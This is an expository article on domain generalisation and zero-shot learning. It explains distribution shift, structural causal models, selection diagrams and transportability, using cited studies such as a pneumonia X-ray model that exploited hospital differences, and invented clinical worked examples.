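# Domain generalisation, zero-shot learning and the assumption of a shared mechanism

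## Sources, targets and causal mechanisms

Domain generalisation and zero-shot learning are machine learning problems in which a model has to predict where it has no labelled examples (inputs paired with the right answers). In domain generalisation, a model learns from data gathered in one or more settings, such as several hospitals, and then predicts in a setting that supplied no data. In zero-shot learning, as the term was originally used, a model uses descriptions to recognise classes it has no examples of, such as an unfamiliar animal species. Many researchers now use "zero-shot" for any prediction made without examples from the setting where the model is used.

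In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new X-rays from both hospitals and on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a neural network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The neural network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on their new X-rays and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

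Much of that 0.931 came from differences between the hospitals rather than signs of pneumonia. Radiographs counted as positive for pneumonia made up 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film is enough to give an AUC of 0.861. A network can do this because the image reveals the hospital; a separate network identified it correctly for more than 99.9% of the films from these two sites. Within a single hospital, the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH), no better than in Indiana.

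To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets in which only the pneumonia rates of the two hospitals varied. With a rate of 5% at each, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 films there were positive, but the pattern is clear enough. The network had learned a link between hospital and disease that held only in the training data.

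A more recent case has a different cause. In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that finds self-harm in emergency nurses' notes. The area under its precision-recall curve held at 0.84 over four further years at the Melbourne hospital where they had developed the classifier, but was 0.78 at a regional hospital 150 km away. Annotators applied the same definitions at both sites, but the regional nurses worded their notes differently, and more of the self-harm cases there involved swallowed medication.

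To say what two hospitals must have in common for a predictor built in one to work in the other, we need a measure of how well it works and a way to describe how the hospitals differ.

### Risk, and why the usual guarantees lapse

A source domain is a setting with labelled training data, and the target domain is the setting in which the predictor will be used. X denotes the inputs (the film), Y denotes the label (pneumonia or not), and P_S and P_T denote the joint distributions of X and Y in a source and in the target.

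A loss puts a number on how bad a single prediction was. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, use the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the label that actually occurred: 0.105 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.303 if it was 0.1. The risk of a predictor μ is its average loss over a distribution, so its target risk R_T(μ) is the average under P_T. Even an ideal predictor has some risk, because X rarely settles Y completely. The theory therefore works mostly with excess risk,

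R_T(μ) − R_T(μ_best),

where μ_best is the predictor with the lowest target risk of all. Under the logarithmic loss, μ_best is simply the true conditional distribution P_T(y | x).

Nobody can compute a risk directly, since the distribution is unknown. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) instead chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training data. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give the standard justification for the case of two classes, with the error rate as the risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier f in the family under consideration satisfies

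R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + √( [h(ln(2m/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / m ).

Here R_emp is the error rate on the training data, m is the number of training examples, and h is the VC dimension, which measures the family's flexibility as the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For h = 10 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.095 with ten thousand examples and 0.012 with a million, so the training error is a reliable guide when there is enough data.

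The proof assumes that the training examples and future cases are independent draws from one distribution. If the examples come from P_S and the future cases from P_T, the inequality still bounds the source risk but not the target risk, and more source data only tighten the bound on the source risk.

In an example from Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, Y is a fair coin toss in the source, whatever X is, but equals X nine times out of ten in the target. A learner with unlimited source data would predict 0.5 in every case, which has a target risk of 0.693, compared with 0.325 for the best predictor. More source data would not reduce the excess risk of 0.368.

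### Structural causal models and mechanisms

If there is no limit on how the target may differ from the source, source data provide no information about the target. A guarantee therefore requires an assumption about what stays the same, and the causal approach makes that assumption about the processes that generate the data.

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the model leaves out. For example, a much simplified, invented model of a hospital could have three binary variables. Z is 1 if the patient is an inpatient, Y is 1 if the patient has pneumonia, and X is 1 if the chest X-ray shows a cloudy patch.

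- Z := 1 if U_Z < 0.8, otherwise 0
- Y := 1 if U_Y < 0.02 + 0.38·Z, otherwise 0
- X := 1 if U_X < 0.1 + 0.8·Y, otherwise 0

Each U is an independent random number between 0 and 1. So 80% of patients are inpatients, 40% of inpatients and 2% of outpatients have pneumonia, and the patch appears on 90% of films from patients with pneumonia and 10% of films from patients without it. The sign := means that the right side causes the left, so curing the patient would change the film, but retouching the film would not change the patient. The model's causal diagram, Z → Y → X, has one arrow for each direct cause.

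The mechanism of a variable is its function together with the distribution of its noise. Because the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution splits into one factor for each mechanism:

P(z, y, x) = P(z) · P(y | z) · P(x | y).

Now suppose the target is a clinic where only 10% of patients are inpatients. This changes only the mechanism of Z, but much of the joint distribution changes as a result. The share of patients with pneumonia falls from 32.4% to 5.8%, and the probability of pneumonia given a cloudy patch falls from 81% to 36%. A predictor that learned from films alone in the hospital will therefore raise far too many alarms in the clinic, even though pneumonia is as common as before within each group of patients and looks the same on film. A predictor that uses both the film and the patient's status avoids this problem. Given a patch, the probability of pneumonia is 86%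 for an inpatient and 16% for an outpatient in both places, because it depends only on the mechanisms of Y and X.

A shared mechanism is one with the same function and the same noise distribution in a source and in the target. The discrepancy set, usually written Δ, contains the variables whose mechanisms may differ between two domains; in the example it is {Z}. The word "may" matters. Putting a variable into Δ commits the analyst to nothing, and leaving it out asserts that its mechanism is exactly the same in both places. With several sources there is one such set for each pair of domains. In an illustration by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, the label's mechanism is the same in the target as in the second of two sources, while the mechanism of another variable may differ between those same two domains. (A selection diagram draws this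 information onto the causal diagram.)

Under this definition, a change in the noise alone changes the mechanism, so a scanner that forms images in the same way but with more random speckle has a different mechanism. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) treat this as a separate and more hopeful case, in which the function carries over and only the noise needs relearning. Their method for this case assumes that the noise is added to the function's output, and it needs data from the target.

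In an SCM, one equation can be changed without changing the others, by construction. Whether real systems also allow this is an empirical question. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) proposes that they do, as a principle of independent causal mechanisms, and adds the hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms rather than all of them. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) supports the idea by counting the actions each change requires. If X causes Y, a single action can change P(X) or P(Y | X) without changing the other, whereas changing P(Y) without changing P(X | Y) requires a contrived combination of actions. This is a reason to expect mechanisms to change separately, but it does not show that any particular mechanism has stayed the same.

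A predictor can also fail in the target when the mechanism is shared, if it does not rely on that mechanism. Javidian (2026), in *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, simulated a quantity with a few stable causes and many proxies, variables that track those causes without affecting the quantity. In the target, the proxies' relation to the causes changed sign, but the mechanism of the quantity stayed the same. A predictor restricted to the causes explained most of the variation in the target (R² = 0.82). One that had to compress all the inputs into a short summary relied on the proxies and did far worse than guessing the average (R² = −15.89).

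### Kinds of distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of X and Y changes. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. In label shift, also called "prior probability shift" or "prevalence shift", P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. In the remaining case, P(Y | X) itself changes. How each shift relates to the causal mechanisms depends on whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

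| Shift | Mechanism that changes if X causes Y | Mechanism that changes if Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | that of X | that of X, in a way that leaves each input equally good evidence about Y; otherwise both, in step |
| Label shift | normally both, in step | that of Y |
| Change in P(Y given X) | that of Y, perhaps with that of X | that of Y, that of X, or both |

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest finding the causal direction between image and label by asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. If the label is a tumour outline that a radiologist draws on a scan, editing the scan would change the outline, so the image causes the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, because it reflects the disease that produced the image.

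When X causes Y, a change to an older patient population or a different mix of tumours is covariate shift, and the rule for outlining tumours still holds. In practice, the rule transfers only where the source data include the kinds of image that occur in the target. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that, with finite samples, a simple function that fits well where source inputs are common may fit badly where target inputs are common, even though P(Y | X) is the same in both. If annotators in the target follow a different grading scale, the mechanism that produces Y has changed, and Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or re-annotating some of the data.

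When Y causes X, as a disease causes what appears on a film, a change in the disease's prevalence alters P(Y | X) even though the films of sick and healthy patients look the same as before. Bayes' rule can correct for this, because P_T(y | x) is proportional to P_S(x | y) · P_T(y), where P_S(x | y) comes from the source and P_T(y) is the disease rate in the target. The correction requires an estimate of the target rate, perhaps from an epidemiological survey, and assumes that nothing else has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that recalibrating for prevalence relies on the absence of other shifts, while methods that correct for a change of scanner fail when prevalence has changed.

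Real datasets usually differ in several ways at once. In the pneumonia study, both the patients and the equipment differed. Most Mount Sinai films came from portable scanners used on inpatients, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels came from radiologists' written reports, which makes them partly an effect of the film, and the Mount Sinai software counted a film as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. At least three mechanisms probably differed, including the one that produced the labels, and Zech and colleagues could not determine how much each contributed.

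### What target data each setting allows

The settings that researchers study differ in what the learner has from the target before it must predict there.

| Setting | Labelled training data | Data from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | one or more source domains | none |
| Zero-shot learning (original sense) | examples of other classes | descriptions of the new classes, no examples |
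| Unsupervised domain adaptation | one or more source domains | inputs without labels |
| Few-shot supervised domain adaptation | one or more source domains | a few labelled examples |

Researchers use these terms differently. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) use "domain adaptation" for the setting with unlabelled target inputs, whereas Jalaldoust and Bareinboim use it for the setting with a small labelled sample. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also treat "zero-shot" and "domain generalisation" as names for the same setting. Javidian describes the source-trained predictor as deployed zero-shot even though unlabelled target data are available.

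Which assumptions a learner can check depends on the target data it has. A few labelled examples give a direct but rough test of whether P(Y | X) has changed. Unlabelled inputs can reveal a change in P(X), but on their own they cannot show whether P(Y | X) has changed. In domain generalisation the learner has no target data, so it has to assume some invariance between training and test domains, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out. Their survey of methods found that algorithms differ in which invariances they assume.

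## When the target's label is produced as in a source

The simplest invariance to assume is that Y has the same mechanism in the target as in a source. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim work out what follows when a single input X causes Y and no hidden variable affects both.

As an invented example, take a general hospital (the source) and a cancer clinic (the target) where radiologists read lung scans. X is 1 if the scan shows a large nodule, and Y is 1 if the radiologist orders a follow-up scan. The radiologists in both places follow the same guidelines and are equally consistent, so the two places share the mechanism

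Y := 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.8·X, otherwise 0,

where U_Y is again a random number between 0 and 1. Only the patients differ. Large nodules appear on 1% of scans at the hospital and 50% at the clinic, so the discrepancy set is {X}. Radiologists order a follow-up after 10.8% of scans at the hospital and 50% at the clinic. Given a large nodule, however, the figure is 90% in both places, and without one it is 10% in both.

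### Why the conditional distribution carries over

The same equality holds for any shared mechanism of this kind. Let f_S and f_T be the functions that set Y in the source and the target, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For any input x that occurs in both domains:

1. P_T(y | x) = Σ_u P_T(y | x, u) · P_T(u | x). This averages over the possible values u of Y's noise. It is a rule of probability and assumes nothing about causes.
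2. … = Σ_u 1[f_T(x, u) = y] · P_T(u). Given x and u, the function settles Y, so each probability of y becomes 0 or 1. Writing P_T(u) in place of P_T(u | x) assumes that the noise is independent of X, which a hidden common cause of X and Y would usually violate.
3. … = Σ_u 1[f_S(x, u) = y] · P_S(u). This is where the shared mechanism comes in. The function is the same, and so is the distribution of the noise.
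4. … = P_S(y | x). This repeats steps 1 and 2 in reverse for the source, so the noise must be independent of X there too.

No step uses the mechanism of X, so that mechanism can differ between domains as long as x is possible in both. This is covariate shift, with a causal reason for P(Y | X) to stay the same.

Some standard illustrations of covariate shift lack that reason. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ in demographics while the relationship between symptoms and disease stays the same. But diseases cause symptoms, so the derivation does not apply, and a difference in prevalence between the hospitals would usually change that relationship.

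A shared mechanism is sufficient but not necessary for equal conditional distributions. If the clinic instead used the rule "Y := 1 if U_Y > 0.9 − 0.8·X", the function would be different but would give the same 90% and 10%. Some theory assumes less than equal conditional distributions. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) requires only that the average of Y given X be the same in both domains, so a numerical label could be noisier in the target.

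### The guarantee and the overlap it needs

If the conditional distributions are equal, the best predictor in the source is also the best in the target. The learner still has to estimate it from N source examples. Let k be the number of combinations of input and label, and suppose every combination has a probability above some ε in both domains. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim adapt a standard result for ERM: with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk in the source is at most

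8 · [ln(1/δ) + k · ln(1 + N/k)] / (ε · N).

Apart from the logarithm, this falls as 1/N, whereas the bound for classifiers in the previous section fell only as one over the square root of the sample size. The rate is faster here because, near its minimum, the logarithmic loss grows with the square of the error in the predicted probabilities, and that error shrinks as 1/√N.

The next step is to convert this into a bound for the target. Let D(x) be the average extra loss at input x from using the predictor μ instead of the true conditional distribution. D(x) is the same in both domains, because P(y | x) is. The domains differ only in how often each x occurs, so

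R_T(μ) − R_T(μ_best) = Σ_x P_T(x) · D(x) = Σ_x [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] · P_S(x) · D(x) ≤ α · [R_S(μ) − R_S(μ_best)],

where α is the largest value of P_T(x)/P_S(x) over all inputs. This factor measures overlap. In the example, a large nodule has probability 0.01 in the source and 0.5 in the target, so α = 50 and the bound is 50 times what it would be if the two places had the same mix of scans.

Every input has a source probability of at least ε, so α is at most 1/ε. The excess risk in the target is therefore guaranteed to be of order k/(ε²N), compared with k/(εn) for learning from n labelled target examples alone. The guarantee depends on the size of the large source sample instead of the small target sample, so it holds even if n is zero.

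Jalaldoust and Bareinboim acknowledge that this bound is loose. Taken literally, it favours the source data only when N is greater than n/ε. In the example, ε must be below 0.001, the share of hospital scans that show a large nodule but lead to no follow-up, so the hospital would need over a thousand times as many scans as the clinic.

A direct calculation gives a better idea of what the source data are worth. Estimating a probability from m examples adds about 1/(2m) to the average logarithmic loss. About 1,000 of the 100,000 hospital scans show a large nodule, so the excess risk at the clinic is about 0.00025. Target-only learning would need about 4,000 labelled clinic scans to do as well. The poor overlap therefore reduces the value of the hospital scans by a factor of about 25, half of what the bound allows for, but they are still very useful if the clinic has only a hundred labelled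 scans.

Suppose the hospital sends every patient with a large nodule to the clinic before scanning them. P_S(x) is then zero for x = 1, α is infinite, and step 4 of the derivation can no longer arrive at a source distribution. The mechanism is still shared, but the hospital has no scans of large nodules from which to learn it. The true mechanism and a rule that ignores the nodule therefore fit the hospital's data equally well. A learner that chose the second rule would predict a follow-up for 10% of large nodules instead of 90%, for an excess risk of 0.88. Predicting 50% for every scan would be better, with an excess risk of 0.368.

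With continuous inputs, such as the nodule's diameter in millimetres, the source may contain no exact match for a target input even when overlap is good. The learner then has to rely on similar inputs having similar labels. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) explains that, without an assumed formula for the function, source data help at a target point only if some of them lie close to it. A lower bound in *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) implies that even an extremely smooth function does not make up for poor transfer, which can occur when extreme inputs are much more common in the target than in the source.

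Assuming a formula makes extrapolation possible. For instance, if the probability of a follow-up rises linearly with diameter, small nodules provide information about large ones. The formula is an extra assumption that a shared mechanism does not supply, and the shift must still be limited. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, and their positive results still require the change in inputs to be mild enough for errors in the source to provide information about errors in the target.

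In domain generalisation, the learner cannot calculate α because it has no target inputs from which to estimate P_T(x). It can still use the same method whatever α is. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a single estimator whose error adapts to how well the source transfers to the target, even though the estimator is designed without that knowledge. But without target inputs nobody can tell how large the error will be, so domain generalisation has to assume overlap as well as a shared mechanism. A learner with unlabelled target inputs can estimate the ratio P_T(x)/P_S(x) and give more weight to source examples that are typical of the target, but reweighting cannot help with inputs that never occur in the source.

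### Several sources, one of which matches

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume overlap and ask which sources are useful, whereas much of the theory of domain adaptation assumes that every source is useful and treats poor overlap as the main difficulty.

In an earlier version of the paper, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim answer this for K sources with N examples each. Their procedure uses the discrepancy sets to find the sources in which Y has the same mechanism as in the target, and pools only the data from those sources. One matching source is enough for the excess risk to fall as 1/N.

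It matters that the learner ignores the other sources. Suppose two more hospitals each supply as many scans as the first, with the same mix of nodules, but their radiologists order a follow-up for half of all patients, whatever the scan shows. ERM on the data from all three would learn a follow-up probability of 63% given a large nodule and 37% otherwise. As the hospitals added scans, its excess risk at the clinic would approach 0.186. If the learner used only the matching hospital, the excess risk would approach zero.

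When several sources match, they can also fill gaps in each other's inputs. If one hospital scans only adults and another only children, neither hospital's data fully cover the patients of a clinic that sees both, but their pooled data may. The relevant ratio then compares the target's inputs with the pooled inputs.

All this depends on knowing which sources match the target. Without that knowledge, a learner with n labelled target examples can train a predictor on each of the 2^K subsets of the K sources, together with half of the target examples, and keep the predictor that does best on the other half. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show that this selection adds error of order √(K/n), which more source data do not reduce. For ten sources and a thousand target examples, there are 1,024 predictors to compare and √(K/n) is 0.1.

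Domain generalisation provides no target examples on which to run this trial, so the knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as the hospitals' guidelines. Kostin and colleagues point out that in practice we typically lack such causal knowledge and can only list candidate predictors that might carry over.

### Two meanings of "domain generalisation" and "zero-shot"

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim say that the case where the target's label is produced as in a source is called "transportable" in causal inference and "domain generalization or zero-shot learning" elsewhere. Their introduction, however, defines domain generalisation in the usual way, by the lack of target data. The term therefore covers both a restriction on data access and a condition for success, namely that the target shares a source's mechanism. "Zero-shot" has the same two meanings here, apart from its original sense.

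A learner can follow the rule even when the condition fails. In the previous section's example, Y was a coin toss in the source but usually equalled X in the target. Learning from that source with no target data is domain generalisation by the introduction's definition, but no method can work out the target's mechanism from the source. Adding more sources may not reveal the problem. If Y were a coin toss in all of them, they would agree perfectly, and a learner that took agreement as a sign of a stable mechanism would grow more confident with each added source.

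A target can share a source's mechanism even when some target labels are available. If the clinic shares the first hospital's mechanism and provides a hundred labelled scans, the problem becomes supervised domain adaptation. P_T(y | x) is still transportable, and most of the accuracy still comes from the hospital's 100,000 scans.

It is clearer to use "domain generalisation" for the rule about data and "transportable" for the condition. A quantity is transportable if the source distributions and the stated causal assumptions determine it uniquely, so transportability depends partly on what the analyst is willing to assert. Suppose the two mechanisms are in fact identical, but the analyst is unsure and puts Y in the discrepancy set. P_T(y | x) is then not transportable, because the assumptions also allow the clinic's mechanism to be quite different from the hospital's. The hospital's predictor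 would still work at the clinic, but nobody could have guaranteed that in advance.

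## Reading from a causal diagram what can be transferred

When a single input causes the label, a predictor trained in the source domain works in the target if the two domains share a mechanism and overlap enough. But most predictors use several features, some of them causes of the label and some effects, and the domains may differ in any of them. In *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) showed how to use a causal diagram to work out which quantities carry over.

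### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram is a causal diagram with extra nodes, usually labelled S, that show where two domains may differ. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ, so there is one such arrow for each member of the discrepancy set. S stands for everything that makes the domains differ, and moving from the source to the target means changing its value. In the first section's example, inpatient status Z affects pneumonia Y, which affects the film X, and the hospital and the clinic differ only in their share of inpatients. The selection diagram is

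S → Z → Y → X.

As with the discrepancy set, the assumptions are expressed by what the analyst leaves out, and here the omissions include an arrow from S to Y. A double-headed arrow between two variables means that a hidden factor affects both.

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) also assumes that each variable has the same direct causes in both domains. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim point out that this assumption excludes cases where the same rule determines the label in both domains but takes different inputs in each.

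To see whether a difference at S can affect a prediction of Y, one follows every path from S to Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Whether a path carries information depends on which variables we already know:

- In a chain, A → B → C, information passes between A and C unless we know B.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the same is true. Ice cream sales and sunburn go together because hot weather causes both, but among days of equal heat the link disappears.
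- In a collider, A → B ← C, no information passes unless we know B or something that B affects. Two coin tosses tell us nothing about each other. But once we learn that at least one came up tails, heads on the first means tails on the second.

A path is blocked if any point on it blocks information. A set of features d-separates S from Y if knowing those features blocks every path between S and Y. The distribution of Y given those features is then the same in both domains.

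In the pneumonia example, using only the film as a feature leaves the path S → Z → Y open, while adding the patient's inpatient status blocks it. If the clinic also has a different scanner, the diagram needs a second arrow, S → X. The film is then a collider on the path S → X ← Y, so using it as a feature opens that path. A prediction from inpatient status alone still carries over, but one from status and film together may not.

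### The definition, and the two-city example

An open path means only that this distribution may change. The analyst may still be able to compute the target's version from other quantities that carry over, so transportability is broader than d-separation.

Pearl and Bareinboim write P* for distributions in the target. In Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's version of the definition, a prediction P*(y | x) made with no target data is transportable if it is the same in every collection of structural causal models that fits the selection diagram and reproduces the source distributions exactly. Each collection has one model for each source and one for the target. Finding two collections that give different P*(y | x) is enough to show that the prediction is not transportable.

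Pearl and Bareinboim originally asked this question about experiments. They write P(y | do(x)) for the distribution of Y when an experimenter sets X to x for everyone, as opposed to P(y | x), the distribution among people who happen to have X = x. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure how a treatment X affects an outcome Y in each age group z. They want to know the average effect in New York, where people are older and nobody has run a trial. Age affects both the outcome and who seeks treatment, and S points only at age. The derivation has three steps:

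1. P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | do(x)). This is a rule of probability.
2. … = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) · P*(z). Treating people does not change their age.
3. … = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z). In an experiment, the only path from S to Y runs through age, so knowing age blocks it.

The last line, the transport formula, combines the trial results from Los Angeles with the age distribution of New York. In an invented example, the treatment cures 70% of people under 60 and 40% of older people, and 70% of people in Los Angeles but 40% in New York are under 60. The cure rate is then 61% in Los Angeles and 52% in New York.

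The formula would be wrong if Z were language skill instead of age. Suppose skill depends on a person's age, which neither study recorded, but has no effect on treatment or outcome. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers simply acquire the skill at a different age, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment. If the same numbers were cure rates for two levels of skill, the correct answer would be 61%, but reweighting would give 52%. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any data on X, Y and Z that fit this second story also fit the first, so the data cannot determine which formula is right.

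The transport formula requires P*(z), the age distribution in New York, which a census can easily supply for a trial. Domain generalisation does not allow even that much target data. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, note that even a transportable formula is then impossible to evaluate if it contains target quantities. The average effect in New York is transportable under Pearl and Bareinboim's definition, which lets the analyst use observations from the target, but not under Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's, which excludes them.

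*From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) shows how the need for target data depends on where the domains differ. For example, a company knows its customers' ages, which advertisement format each one saw, and whether they bought the product. Age affects both the format and the purchase. The company is expanding to a new country and wants to predict purchases there from the format alone.

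| What differs in the new country | What the company needs from it |
|---|---|
| Customers' ages | the age distribution |
| How the company chooses the format | how often each age group sees each format |
| Buying behaviour | purchases, along with formats and ages |

In the first two cases, the company could do without target data by also using age as a feature. Format and age together block every path from S to the purchase, so the old country's predictor applies unchanged. Leaving out a feature can therefore prevent a prediction from carrying over.

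### What completeness means

If an analyst fails to find a formula, there may be none, or the analyst may have missed it. A complete method removes this doubt because it finds a formula whenever one exists.

In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) gave an algorithm that takes a selection diagram and breaks the target effect into smaller pieces. It checks whether each piece can be computed from the source's experiments or the target's observations. If a piece can't be computed from either, the algorithm stops and returns the part of the diagram responsible. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that the algorithm is complete for causal effects, meaning that whenever it stops this way, two models exist that agree on all the available data but disagree on the target effect.

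Their simplest example has a treatment X that affects Y, a hidden factor U that affects both, and an arrow from S to Y. U is a fair coin toss, and people left to themselves always have X = U. In the source, Y is 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they match. The two models differ only in how the target sets Y:

- In model A, the target reverses the rule, so Y is 1 if X and U match.
- In model B, Y is always 1 in the target.

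Without intervention, X and U always match in the target, so Y always equals 1 under both models. The source data are also the same under both. But if an experimenter in the target sets X to 1 for everyone, Y equals 1 half the time under model A and always under model B. Source experiments and target observations therefore cannot distinguish between the models, however large the samples.

Correa and Bareinboim gave the first complete procedure for deciding whether an ordinary prediction, P*(y | x), is transportable. It uses the full source distribution and target data on whichever variables are available.

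Completeness does not protect against a wrong diagram. If the analyst omits a necessary arrow from S, the algorithm may return a formula that gives wrong answers in the target. A negative verdict means only that no formula works for all the functions and noise distributions the diagram allows. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a worst-case analysis and note that further assumptions, such as additive effects, can make more quantities transportable. The verdict is also all or nothing, even though the same information may narrow a non-transportable quantity to a useful range.

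### Two sources, neither with the right predictor

With several sources, a prediction can be transportable even when no single source's predictor is right for the target. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give a formula for one such case in *Causal Transportability*. There are two features, X1 and X2. X1 causes the label Y, and X1 and Y both cause X2. The target shares the mechanism of X2 with source 1 and the mechanism of Y with source 2.

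As an invented example, let X1 be 1 if a patient smokes, Y be 1 if the patient has a lung disease, and X2 be 1 if a breathing test gives an abnormal result. Smoking and the disease both affect the test. A new clinic (the target) wants to predict the disease from smoking and the test, and two hospitals have data:

- A hospital in a mining town (source 1) uses the same testing device as the clinic, but dust makes the disease more common among its patients.
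- A city hospital (source 2) has patients who get the disease in the same way as the clinic's, but it uses an older device.

No hidden factor affects more than one of the three variables. S1 marks the difference between the mining hospital and the clinic, and S2 the difference between the city hospital and the clinic. The selection diagram adds the arrows S1 → Y and S2 → X2 to the causal ones.

Neither hospital's predictor comes with a guarantee. For the mining hospital, S1 points straight at the label. For the city hospital, the test is a collider on the path S2 → X2 ← Y, so using it as a feature opens the path. The solution is to split the prediction into parts that do carry over:

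1. P*(y | x1, x2) ∝ P*(x2 | y, x1) · P*(y | x1). This is Bayes' rule. The sign ∝ means that the right side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities of y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 1.
2. P*(y | x1) = P2(y | x1), where P2 is the city hospital's distribution. The test is not among the known variables here, so it blocks both paths from S2 to Y.
3. P*(x2 | y, x1) = P1(x2 | y, x1), where P1 is the mining hospital's distribution. Knowing Y blocks the path S1 → Y → X2. It also opens the path S1 → Y ← X1 → X2, but knowing X1 blocks that one.

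The result is

P*(y | x1, x2) ∝ P1(x2 | y, x1) · P2(y | x1).

Every term on the right comes from a source, so the clinic does not have to supply any data, but the sources must include the relevant patients. Predictions for smokers require data on smokers from the city hospital, and data on smokers both with and without the disease from the mining hospital.

Suppose 30% of smokers in the city hospital have the disease, and the newer device gives an abnormal result for 80% of smokers with the disease and 20% of smokers without it. For a smoker with an abnormal result, the two products are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for disease and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for no disease. The probability of disease is therefore 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

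The hospitals' own predictors also depend on the mechanisms the clinic does not share. Suppose 60% of smokers in the mining hospital have the disease, and the city hospital's older device gives an abnormal result for 60% of smokers with the disease and 30% of those without it. The table shows each predictor's probability of disease for a smoker and its risk under logarithmic loss among smokers at the clinic.

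| Predictor | Abnormal test | Normal test | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined formula | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.447 |
| Both hospitals' data pooled, with equal numbers of smokers | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.487 |
| City hospital only | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.492 |
| Mining hospital only | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.566 |
| City hospital, ignoring the test | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.611 |

When the test is normal, the right answer (0.10) is lower than either hospital's answer. ERM on pooled data can only give a weighted average of those two answers, so it would be wrong however the hospitals were mixed and however many patients were included.

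The prediction in the last row, from smoking alone, is transportable and correct, since exactly 30% of the clinic's smokers have the disease. It still has the highest risk in the table because it does not use the test. Transportability ensures that a prediction is right given the features it uses, but those features may not be very informative.

### Transportable representations

Modern predictors usually convert raw features X into a representation R = φ(X), such as a score or the output of a neural network's inner layers, and then predict Y from R. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim extend the theory to this case. A representation is transportable if, for every value r, all models that fit the selection diagram and the source data give the same average of Y given R = r in the target.

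When the features cause the label and only their distribution changes, the full list of features is transportable, as in the previous section. A summary of them may not be. Suppose that radiologists in a hospital and a clinic follow the same rule and order a follow-up for 90% of scans that show only a nodule and 10% of scans that show only a scar. Let R be the number of findings, which is the sum of the two features. A scan with R = 1 shows either a nodule or a scar, so the follow-up rate is

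0.9 · P*(nodule | R = 1) + 0.1 · P*(scar | R = 1).

The rates 0.9 and 0.1 carry over, but the two probabilities depend on the mix of scans, which can differ between the hospital and the clinic. If a tenth of the hospital's one-finding scans show a nodule, its rate is 18%. If half of the clinic's do, its rate is 50%. Before seeing any clinic data, the analyst can say only that the clinic's rate lies between 10% and 90%.

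R fails to transport because it gives different combinations of findings the same value. Nodule + 2 × scar is also a single number, but each of its four values corresponds to exactly one combination, so it transports just as the full list does. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim obtain the same result for any number of yes-or-no features by giving them random weights, which almost surely makes every total unique. In their simulated example with four features, the plain sum showed which label was more likely only when all four features were present.

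A shared label mechanism is therefore not enough if the representation merges inputs with different label probabilities. This matters for neural networks, which usually discard some information in their inputs. Merging inputs with the same label probability does no harm.

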